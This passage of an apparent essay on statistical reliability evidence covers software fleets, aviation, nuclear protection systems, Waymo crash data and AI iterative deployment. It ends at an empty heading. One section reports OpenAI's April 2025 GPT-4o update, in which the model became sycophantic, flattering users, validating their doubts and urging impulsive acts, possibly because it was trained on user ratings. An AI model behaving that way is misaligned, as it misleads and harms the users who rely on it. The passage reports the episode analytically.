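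Shutdowns are also hard to miss, because the crew knows that an engine has stopped and the manufacturer must give the FAA the serial number, the phase of flight, the weather and the cause. The manufacturer must also report cases where an engine kept running but didn't deliver the thrust the crew wanted. If the fleet's shutdown rate is above the 0.02 or 0.01 limit, the manufacturer must correct each cause it can identify, where technically feasible.

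The main advantage is that the FAA can count a frequent, survivable event and use it to estimate a rare, fatal one. Around 2000, Defense Daily calculated that at 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a twin-engine aircraft on eight-hour flights would have an engine shut down about once in 6,200 flights. At the same rate, the remaining engine has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of stopping during a three-hour diversion. If the engines fail independently, both stop on about one flight in 200 million, which is too rare to measure directly.

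The multiplication is invalid if both engines stop for the same reason, such as contaminated fuel, a mechanic's mistake on both engines, or a fault in their shared control software. Engineers would learn almost nothing about that software fault from a thousand single-engine shutdowns caused by broken parts. A rare design fault in software often causes no minor failures that could be counted before a serious one.

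### What a very large record earns

On this view, a failure-free record can be strong evidence of safety when every condition holds. A fleet of 100,000 pumps would accumulate 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. If none of the control programs failed, the record would meet the numerical requirement for SIL 4, whatever methods the programmers had used. Similarly, a billion conversations with one unchanged AI model, with no harmful failures, would limit the failure rate to 3 per billion conversations at 95% confidence, provided that future users asked for the same mix of things and someone would have noticed every harmful answer.

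A failure-free record can only put a limit on the failure rate, and Ladkin notes that some uncertainty remains however long the record is. If the requirement is that a failure must never happen, statistical evidence alone can't show that the system meets it.

The limit is also an average over the whole fleet. Suppose ten of the 100,000 pumps are at a plant with unusual pressure readings, and only those readings can trigger the fault. These ten pumps contribute 300,000 of the fleet's 3 billion clean hours. The limit for these pumps is therefore 1 failure in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times weaker than the fleet's limit and only just reaches SIL 1.

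## The view that an operating record supports only modest claims

Some reliability researchers think a clean record supports predictions only for roughly as much future operation as it covers, even if the demands are independent, the future resembles the past and somebody notices every failure. In their view, predicting much further ahead requires other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this case with a short calculation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

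### Even odds of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini wanted a probability for the failure rate itself, which the $3/T$ bound doesn't give. They used Bayes' theorem, which combines an opinion held before seeing the evidence (the prior) with the evidence to give an updated opinion (the posterior). To represent near-total ignorance, they chose a flat prior, which gives every failure rate $\lambda$ the same weight.

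A program with failure rate $\lambda$ gets through $t_0$ hours without a failure with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Multiplying the flat prior by this, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior

$$p(\lambda \mid \text{no failures in } t_0) = t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}.$$

High rates are now unlikely, because they would probably have produced a failure already. At a given rate, the program survives a further $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Nobody knows the rate, so the last step is to average over the posterior:

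$$P(\text{no failures in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t + t_0}.$$

If $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability of no failure is one half. After a million failure-free hours, the pumps' control program has even odds of lasting another million hours and a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another ten million. By the same arithmetic, an AI model that has completed a billion conversations without failure has a 1 in 11 chance of completing the next ten billion without one.

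The flat prior also gives the $3/T$ bound the meaning people often want it to have. The posterior probability that the rate exceeds $3/t_0$ is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, so someone who really held the flat prior could be 95% sure that the rate was lower.

Hardly anyone holds this uniform prior over failure rates. It gives rates between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as much weight as rates between 0 and 1, and its total weight is infinite, so strictly speaking it isn't a probability distribution. Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic". They defend using it on the grounds that, although people can quibble about how to represent ignorance, no reasonable choice of prior makes up a shortfall of several orders of magnitude.

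### Why one failure in a billion hours is out of reach

Airliners have a shortfall of that size. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, a single critical system would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

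By their formula, a 50% chance of flying the next billion hours without a failure requires a billion failure-free hours first. The 10% figure implies that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in its 30 years, a tenth of the hours needed. A 90% chance that such a fleet will have no failures in its service life requires $t_0 = 9t$, or 900 million failure-free hours beforehand. A fleet of that size would take 270 years to fly that many hours.

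An observer with a real opinion about the program can do better, but the opinion then does most of the work. Littlewood and Strigini describe opinions with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, for which the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is

$$\left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^a.$$

(The flat prior is the case $a = 1$, $b = 0$.) Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, and the developers can test for only a thousand. An observer with $a = 0.11$ and $b = 837.2$ gives the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test begins. A thousand hours of perfect operation raises that only to 50%, but the observer then concludes that the program meets the requirement. With $a = 0.5$, the observer has to start at 49.9% to reach 50%.

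The opinion might come from the developers' methods. If a method has met its target on all $n$ earlier projects, and the observer began with no idea how well it works, the probability that it succeeds on the next project is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. Littlewood and Strigini regard even this as optimistic, because it assumes that the new project is like the earlier ones and that the earlier ones are known to have succeeded.

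Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion without using Bayes' theorem. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, took as their target a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. They calculated how long engineers would have to run the system to see it fail once. One copy would take 1.14 million years, ten copies would take 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take longer still. (Butler and Finelli also found that removing faults along the way wouldn't shorten the testing nearly enough.)

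Some software can be tested faster than it runs in service. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach the same target in 16 days. With one input an hour, they would need 32 years. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing can't run faster than real time. This is one reason statistical testing has worked for reactor shutdown systems and not for flight controls.

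Butler and Finelli thought that developers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies. Fleets of cheap products can be much larger, and 100,000 pumps would accumulate ten billion hours in about 11 years. For products made in such numbers, a shortage of operating hours may no longer be the main obstacle.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper after 20 years and describe a similar change in testing. Computers had become so cheap that engineers could simulate far more demands than before. The main doubts were then whether the test equipment produced realistic demands and recognised wrong answers, which more demands of the same kind could not settle. Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message was valid. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B had needed a probability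 of failure on demand of 1 in 10 million, and the one proposed for a new British reactor needed 1 in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini also made clear that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software, although others had often cited them for one, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it and how confident they need to be.

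Littlewood and Strigini also objected to people who used their argument to defend the aviation rules. These people reasoned that because nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini think a calculation is useful even when it shows weak grounds for confidence. The regulator can then refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less demanding requirement, at least for the first years of service, and openly defend that requirement as a decision about acceptable risk.

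### Conservative Bayesian inference

The designers of Sizewell B, which went through licensing in the early 1990s, originally wanted its software-based protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim.

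Bishop and colleagues noticed that people in these discussions who were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 proposed to claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that figure as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked whether mathematics could ever justify this informal argument, and developed the method now called conservative Bayesian inference.

A full Bayesian prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. No assessor can justify so many judgments, though an assessor may be able to justify one or two. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only those, considers every prior that agrees with them, and reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of these priors gives.

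In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider how confident an assessor can be that a program meets its requirement after it handles $n$ independent demands without a failure. The requirement is a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 10,000, which is enough for SIL 4. Before these demands, the assessor was 75% confident that the program met the stricter goal its developers worked towards, a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

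The assessor hasn't specified how the 75% is distributed below 1 in 100,000, or where above it the other 25% lies. The worst case puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, because a lower failure probability would make a clean record more likely, and the record would then count more strongly in the program's favour. It puts the whole 25% just above 1 in 10,000, because a program that barely misses the requirement is the hardest bad program to rule out. A program that failed one demand in ten would almost certainly fail within the first hundred, so a clean record would soon rule it out.

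Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence as

$$c = \frac{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.25\,(1-10^{-4})^n}.$$

The better program has a 90% chance of handling 10,000 demands without a failure, and the worse one has a 37% chance. After such a record, the confidence that the program is the better one is 0.679 / (0.679 + 0.092), or 88%. For 30,000 demands without a failure, the chances are 74% and 5%, and the confidence is 98%.

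The same calculation is quicker in odds. The assessor starts at 3 to 1 in favour of the program, and every 10,000 clean demands multiply the odds by about 2.5, whatever they were before. The starting confidence therefore matters a good deal:

| Confidence before testing | After 10,000 clean demands | After 30,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 21% | 62% |
| 50% | 71% | 94% |
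| 75% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

An assessor who starts with no confidence that the developers met their goal never gains any, however long the operating record. This seemingly absurd result follows from the method because, without some stated belief, nothing rules out a prior in which the program is certain to fall just short of the requirement, and no evidence could change that prior.

The formula for development methods gives an idea of the evidence needed to support a starting figure of 75%. An assessor who began with no idea how well the method works, and then learned that both earlier programs built with it had achieved 1 in 100,000, would be at $(2+1)/(2+2)$, or 75%. Confirming either program's figure at 95% confidence from its own record would have taken about 300,000 demands without a failure.

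Bishop and colleagues asked instead how likely the program is to fail on the next demand. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the probability of failure is below 1 in 2,000. Before any testing, the worst case is a 1% chance that the program fails every time, so the expert can claim only a failure probability of about 1 in 95. After just 50 demands without a failure, the expert can claim about 1 in 1,750, because a program that always fails would have failed on the first one.

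After that, the figure hardly changes, approaching 1 in 2,000 but never getting past it, because the expert hasn't said how much better than 1 in 2,000 the program might be. Bishop and colleagues admit that a real expert who had seen a million demands without a failure would surely believe something stronger.

Their solution is for the expert to give some probability, however small, to the program having no faults. A perfect program can't fail, so every demand handled without failure is evidence of perfection, and with enough of them the expert can become almost certain of it. This also removes the even-odds limit. Under the flat prior, the program's chance of avoiding failure falls to zero over a long enough future. But someone who is 70% sure that a program is perfect, and then sees a clean record, can give it at least a 70% chance of never failing. Salako and Zhao consider such a belief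 reasonable for a simple reactor protection system but not for self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to find the worst-case chance that a program handles any given number of future demands without failing, including when its record contains failures. Researchers had previously solved such problems one special case at a time.

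Salako and Muhammad's comparison with an ordinary flat prior shows how much more evidence a cautious assessor needs. For demands, the flat prior gives a chance of $(k+1)/(k+m+1)$ of surviving the next $m$ after $k$ clean ones, which is the counterpart of $t_0/(t+t_0)$. After 4,602 clean demands, the chance of surviving another 46 is 99%. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that the assessor can justify only three facts about the flat prior: how much probability it puts on a chance of failure per demand below 1 in a million, how much above a second threshold, and how much in between. Depending on the second threshold, the assessor now needs between 39,000 and 47,000 clean demands for the same 99%, roughly ten times as many, even though the assessor's stated beliefs all agree with the flat prior.

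A single failure raises the total to about 9,200 demands under the flat prior and to between 52,000 and 63,000 under the conservative one. If the assessor has named only one threshold, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of future survival to zero, and no later run of successes can raise it. This is because the failure has ruled out perfection, and nothing the assessor said excludes a program that almost always fails. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result isn't too harsh, because it accurately reflects how little the assessor was able to say. It suggests that the method suits assessors who already know quite a lot about the program.

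All these calculations assume independent demands, and correlated ones can change the results considerably.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the $3/T$ reasoning to self-driving cars. They used the American traffic death rate for 2013, which Salako and Zhao give as 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. If a fleet drives this far without a death, that is enough to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If one person dies, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

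Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven almost exactly the shorter distance. In September 2026 it published results for just over 270 million driverless miles (Waymo, 2026), and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the total as 271 million through the end of June. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo estimates that this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that its cars had roughly 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

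The evidence for injury crashes is strong. With about 185 events, chance alone could plausibly move the count by about 15%, far less than the 82% difference. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, similarly found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

Carscoops suggests that the cars are probably even safer than these figures imply, since about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach the police, while Waymo must report every crash. This may be true of the 95% figure, which Waymo did not adjust for unreported crashes, but it isn't true of the 82% figure, because Waymo had already raised the human injury rate to allow for them.

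The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo's category "serious injury or worse" covers every crash, whoever was at fault, in which someone died or the police recorded an incapacitating injury. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers on comparable streets at 0.23 such crashes per million miles. That is about 20 times the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, so most of these crashes must be non-fatal, and the 95% figure can't be treated as a reduction in deaths.

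At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 271 million miles, with about a 5% chance of none. Even a record without a death would therefore fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. That threshold is also rough because it uses a national average. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with national averages, because crash rates vary a lot from place to place.

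Conservative Bayesian inference leads to a similar conclusion. In Salako and Zhao's example, cars must have at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, and the developers aim for a rate 100 times lower. If the miles are independent, 271 million of them without a fatal event multiply the odds that the cars meet the requirement by about 15. An assessor who was initially 50% confident that the cars met the developers' goal would become 94% confident that they meet the requirement, and one who started at 10% would reach 62%.

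The results for individual cities show how quickly the evidence weakens as the number of miles falls. Through March 2026, Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injury or worse in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each. The right-hand column below applies the $3/T$ bound to each city.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human serious crashes per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo, 95% confidence |
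|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Waymo's clean record in Los Angeles shows that its rate there is less than half the human one. Its clean record in Atlanta is compatible with a rate more than twice the human one, because human drivers would have averaged only about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance, with about a 29% chance of none.

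There is still a good argument for treating the injury figures as evidence about deaths. Regulators estimate the chance of losing both engines, which is very rare, by counting engine shutdowns, which are fairly common. Similarly, if most road deaths come from the same kinds of crash as most injuries, a fleet with far fewer injuries should have far fewer deaths. Waymo's figures through March 2026 are detailed enough to make this plausible. Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 340. The difference was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 73 for Waymo and 139 expected for human drivers.

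The inference fails for the same reason it can fail for engines. A design fault that every car shares may cause a serious crash before it causes any minor ones, so the count of minor crashes would give no warning of it. The figures also come from a limited range of roads. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, and Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways.

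Suppose several cars from one driverless fleet drive past the barriers into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, but hit nothing. If a single human driver did that, it would be weak evidence that the next driver would do the same. When several cars with the same software do it at the same site, the more likely explanation is a design fault triggered by something about that closure, so any other car in the fleet might do it too. With no collision, these incidents would not appear in the fleet's crash counts, and someone who followed only the injury figures would not learn of them.

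A rough calculation shows that a large danger of this kind could stay hidden. If a shared fault caused one disaster per billion miles, for example by sending a whole group of cars into oncoming traffic, and each disaster killed 30 people, the fault would cause 3 deaths per 100 million miles. That is almost three times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Yet the fleet would have a 76% chance ($e^{-0.271}$) of driving 271 million miles without such a disaster. It could therefore have an injury record as good as Waymo's and still, in the long run, kill more people per mile than human drivers do.

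If no such disaster has happened in 271 million miles, the flat prior gives even odds of driving another 271 million without one. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, and at that pace they would cover that distance in about 16 months. Most engineers would put the odds of avoiding a disaster well above even, and they may be right, but they would need to justify that estimate from what they know about the software, the testing and the roads, not from the mileage alone.

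## The view that a large identical fleet finds and removes faults faster

The calculations so far assume that nobody changes the program. In practice, engineers usually repair a design fault once it has caused a failure, and the same repair works on every identical copy. If one pump stops because its two pressure readings are equal, the maker can correct the division and send the new program to every other pump, so that the same fault doesn't stop them too.

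A larger fleet also encounters each trigger condition sooner. If a fault causes one failure in 10 million hours, a single pump would run for more than 1,000 years, on average, before failing from it. A fleet of 100,000 pumps would have its first such failure in about four days, on average.

Engineers use this argument when they choose parts for nuclear power stations. Guerra and Fletcher make it in a 2021 review of commercial off-the-shelf components, summarised by Adelard, a London firm that works on safety-critical systems. Such components typically have more users than custom-built ones, and the extra operating data raises the chance that somebody will detect and fix a systematic fault. Guerra and Fletcher also warn that the safety of these components is difficult to demonstrate.

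### Iterative deployment

OpenAI makes a broader version of the argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating the weaker systems of the day with exaggerated caution, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its early language model GPT-2.

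OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It therefore releases models step by step, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Real use exposes threats that laboratory tests miss, and people have time to adapt before more capable models arrive. OpenAI argues that if progress is continuous in this way, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI's *Our principles* calls the strategy "one of the most important things we've figured out".

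This goes further than the engineers' argument, in which a pump maker repairs the program that failed. OpenAI also wants lessons for future models, though it describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in its post on safety and alignment. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post biases OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He objects to where OpenAI puts the burden of proof, and someone could share that objection and still agree that wide use reveals faults.

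### A limit on the failure rate that remains

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, worked out how much safety repair can provide. (They later helped to develop conservative Bayesian inference.) Suppose that engineers repair every fault as soon as it causes a failure. Let $t$ be the total operating hours of all copies, and take a single fault that causes failures at a rate of $r$ per hour. The chance that it has caused no failure in $t$ hours, and so is still in the program, is $e^{-rt}$. If it is still there, it adds $r$ to the program's failure rate, and otherwise it adds nothing. On average it adds

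$$r\,e^{-rt}.$$

A frequent fault adds little because somebody has almost certainly repaired it. A very rare one adds little because it hardly ever causes a failure. To find the worst case in between, set the derivative with respect to $r$, which is $(1-rt)e^{-rt}$, equal to zero. This gives $r = 1/t$, and substituting that back gives $1/(et)$. No fault can add more than this on average, whatever its rate, so a program that began with $N$ faults has an expected failure rate of at most

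$$\frac{N}{e\,t}.$$

For 100 faults and 10 million fleet hours, the limit is about 3.7 failures per million hours. The table shows what a single fault adds after those 10 million hours.

| Rate of the fault: one failure in | Chance that it remains | Expected failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10 million hours | 37% | 37 |
| 100 million hours | 90% | 9 |
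| 1 billion hours | 99% | 1 |

Unlike the $3/T$ bound, this one doesn't require a failure-free record, or any failure data. That is convenient for buyers. SaRS's *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a chapter in a defence reliability manual, reports that very few commercial software contractors give potential users their failure data. It presents the same result as a mean time to failure of $et/N$.

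The buyer needs an estimate of $N$ instead, and has to accept several assumptions, which Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) list in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*. The assumptions are that the operational profile stays the same, repairing one fault doesn't change the rates of the others, no two faults cause the same failure, and engineers detect and correct every fault the first time it causes a failure.

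The limit also applies to the average failure rate. If all 100 faults had the worst possible rate, about 37 of them, give or take five, would remain after 10 million hours, so the actual failure rate could easily be somewhat above the limit.

Good evidence that $N$, the initial number of faults, is small supports a much stronger prediction of reliability. If a program began with one fault, the chance that the fault stays hidden for $t$ hours and then causes a failure in the next $t$ is $e^{-rt}(1-e^{-rt})$, which is never more than a quarter. The program therefore has at least a 75% chance of lasting as long again, compared with 50% under the flat prior. This minimum rises to 97.5% if there was only a 10% chance that the program had a fault, and drops to 24% if it had five faults.

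### What a larger fleet changes

It matters whose failure rate the limit describes. Suppose $M$ copies run for a calendar time $s$, so that $t = Ms$. The failure rate of each copy is at most $N/(eMs)$, which falls as the fleet grows. The failure rate of the whole fleet is $M$ times as high, so its limit is

$$M \times \frac{N}{e\,M\,s} = \frac{N}{e\,s},$$

and the size of the fleet has cancelled out. The next table applies this to a pump program that began with 100 faults, after 10,000 hours (about 14 months) of continuous running.

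| Pumps | Limit for one pump, failures per million hours | Limit for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | one failure in 11 days |
| 100,000 | 0.037 | one failure in 11 days |
| 10 million | 0.00037 | one failure in 11 days |

An owner of one pump should prefer the larger fleet, because each pump in it fails less often. A regulator who counts every failure in the country sees no improvement, because the additional pumps offset the lower failure rate.

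Under the same assumptions, the fleet can have at most 100 failures in total, since each fault causes one failure and is then removed. Adding pumps makes those failures happen sooner and spreads them over more owners. This is worthwhile when a failure means only a stopped pump and a repair bill.

The argument is even stronger when the alternative is a mixed fleet. Suppose 100 manufacturers each supply 1,000 of the 100,000 pumps, and each writes its own program with its own 100 faults. There are then 10,000 faults to find, and each program gets only a hundredth of the operating hours. The limit for the whole fleet rises a hundredfold, from one failure in 11 days to about nine a day. One advantage of the mixed fleet is that no single fault can stop more than 1,000 pumps.

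### Diminishing returns

The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs achieve less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with data from tests of a command and control system. They used a statistical model to estimate the mean time to the next failure after various numbers of failures had occurred.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Mean time to next failure | Ratio |
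|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini say they saw the same pattern consistently in their own work. They attribute it to how little information the failures provide, which no better statistical model could overcome.

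These figures also show how hard it is to choose $N$. Assuming that the program began with only the 130 faults found so far gives a mean time to failure of at least 1,555, about 50% longer than the estimate in the table. The limit agrees with that estimate only if the program started with at least 192 faults.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) assumed 50% more faults than were detected when applying the limit to field data from a commercial switching system. The same allowance here would give 195 faults and a minimum of 1,037, just below the estimate. This is encouraging, but one set of test data can't show that 50% is generally enough.

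The best-known evidence on rare faults comes from Ed Adams, who spent several years tracing every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used software products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce the results, which were very similar for all nine. The first three columns below give averages across the nine products. The last gives the average time until one such fault first causes a failure in any of 100,000 copies running continuously.

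| Years between failures, one copy | Share of faults | Share of failures | Wait in a fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% | 18 days |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% | 6 days |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% | 44 hours |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% | 14 hours |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% | 4 hours |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% | 83 minutes |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% | 26 minutes |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% | 8 minutes |

About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of execution. The two rarest groups accounted for 61.6% of the repairs but 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would see, while the two most frequent groups accounted for 1.4% of the repairs and 53.7% of the failures. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, but one of the few public ones to include how much people used the software. (IBM had those figures because it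 charged customers for machine time.)

The last column shows that in a large fleet, a fault that hardly any user would meet in a lifetime causes its first failure within weeks. The maker can then repair it for everyone. People usually cite Adams to show that testing can't find most faults, which is right for a test laboratory with a few machines. Even in a large fleet, rarer faults can still go undetected for years. One that causes a failure once in 5 billion hours of execution would take almost six years to appear in 100,000 copies.

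A wide spread of fault rates makes the $N/(et)$ limit too pessimistic, because few of the faults can be near the worst rate at any one time. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, calculated a limit for rates spread over several orders of magnitude, as they appear to be in operating systems from IBM and Stratus. For complex software, this limit is typically two or three times lower than $N/(et)$. In the example of 100 faults and 10 million hours, the limit would fall from 3.7 failures per million hours to between 1.3 and 2.

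A threefold improvement helps little with the most demanding targets. Under the original limit, a program with 100 faults needs about 37 billion hours of operation and repair to reach a rate of one failure in a billion hours, which would take a fleet of 100,000 about 42 years. With the improvement, the fleet would still need 14 or 15 years.

### When repairs go wrong

Engineers don't always find a fault the first time it causes a failure. If $d$ failures occur before each repair, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit becomes $Nd/(et)$, as though the fleet had run for only $t/d$ hours. Ten failures per repair would raise the limit in the main example from 3.7 per million hours to 37.

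Repairs also take time, and a large fleet keeps running meanwhile. Suppose a fault causes one failure in 100,000 hours of operation and the maker needs a week to correct it. A fleet of 1,000 pumps would reveal the fault in about four days and have about two more failures during the week of repair. A fleet of 100,000 would reveal it in about an hour but have about 168 more failures during that week. A maker can get some of the benefit of both early detection and fewer failures by sending a new program to a small part of the fleet first.

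A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair that has no effect is fairly easy to model, that one that makes things worse is much harder to model, and that the possible damage has no upper limit. They see no way to become confident in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from faults introduced while fixing something else. This finding supported the method Cobb and Mills were promoting, which replaces much debugging with proof, but even a lower proportion would matter. If half of all repairs introduce one new fault, a program that starts with 100 faults will have had 200 in total by the time engineers have removed them all, and the later faults will have had less operating time in which to cause a failure. If every repair introduces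 one new fault, the number of faults in the program never falls.

Bishop reports that faulty repairs and changes in use produce a "saw-tooth" pattern, in which the failure rate repeatedly jumps and then declines. The $N/(et)$ limit should still hold over periods longer than these fluctuations. This is reassuring about the total number of minor failures, but much less so about severe failures, because a single jump can be enough to produce one.

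### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Repairing or improving an AI model can involve a much larger change than correcting a line of code. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each major update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, involved further training and often combined many adjustments. One such update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

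The update had done well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By OpenAI's count, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

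This supports the case for wide deployment. A fault that several kinds of test had missed became obvious within three days of general use, and one decision removed it for everyone. OpenAI concluded that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems.

The episode is weaker evidence that a fleet of that size was necessary. The sycophancy appeared in ordinary conversations, so it was more like the most frequent of Adams's faults than the 5,000-year ones. A few testers had already noticed that something seemed off, and the small trial had exposed users to the fault but measured the wrong thing. One suspected cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so collecting more of them would probably have made the update look even better.

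The update also breaks the assumption behind the $N/(et)$ limit that all faults were present in the original model. OpenAI introduced this fault while trying to improve the model. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the fault in combination. Afterwards, the company planned to let volunteers test some updates and give feedback before general release.

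### Faults that wide use reveals too late

Restoring an old version works only if the harm already done is tolerable. Suppose a fault in a program causes one catastrophe per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 100,000 copies running continuously would have its first catastrophe after about 14 months on average, and a fleet of 10 million after about four days. The larger fleet reveals the fault sooner only because the catastrophe happens sooner, and the repair can only prevent later ones.

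Repair also comes too late for the 29 February fault, or for an overflowing counter if all the copies started together, because no copy fails early enough to warn the owners of the others. And a fault goes unrepaired if nobody notices the failures it causes, however many copies fail.

Developers may also decide that a model is too dangerous for general release. OpenAI expects that it may sometimes have to limit a model to trusted users or a restricted environment. This reduces the harm a fault can do but leaves fewer people to find it. Wide use would therefore help least in finding faults in the models that OpenAI considers most dangerous.

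Some failures could occur before a model has any users. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, though OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A model still in training has no fleet, so the only deployment evidence comes from earlier models.

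## What counts as an independent observation

A fleet of 100,000 pumps running the same control program accumulates 100,000 hours of operation every hour. Whether those hours count as 100,000 independent observations or only one depends on what the analyst wants to learn from them.

An owner who plans to keep running the same pumps in the same plants wants to know how often this program fails. The input varies from hour to hour, and each new pair of pressure readings is a fresh draw from the operational profile, so every hour can count as an independent observation. A regulator deciding whether to trust control programs written by the same method wants to know how safe programs of this kind are. For that question, each program is one observation, and the regulator has seen only one program. This is why Littlewood and Strigini wanted people who cite the aviation record in favour of DO-178B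 to count systems rather than flight hours.

A billion conversations with one AI model are a billion observations of that model in its present use, but only one observation of what its training method produces. The number of conversations is the same whether the claim is about the model or the method, so people easily move from the first claim to the second without noticing.

### Effective sample size

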